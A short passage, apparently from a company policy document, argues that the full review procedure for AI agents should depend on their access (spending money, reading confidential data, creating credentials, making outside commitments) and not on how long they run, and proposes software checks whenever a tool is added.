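The lighter procedure suits agents with little access, whatever their size or lifetime. An agent that runs for only ten minutes but has a permanent key to the customer database needs the full procedure, because the key still works after the agent stops. The company should require the full procedure for any agent that can spend money, read confidential data, create credentials or make commitments to outsiders. Software can check for those permissions whenever somebody adds a tool.
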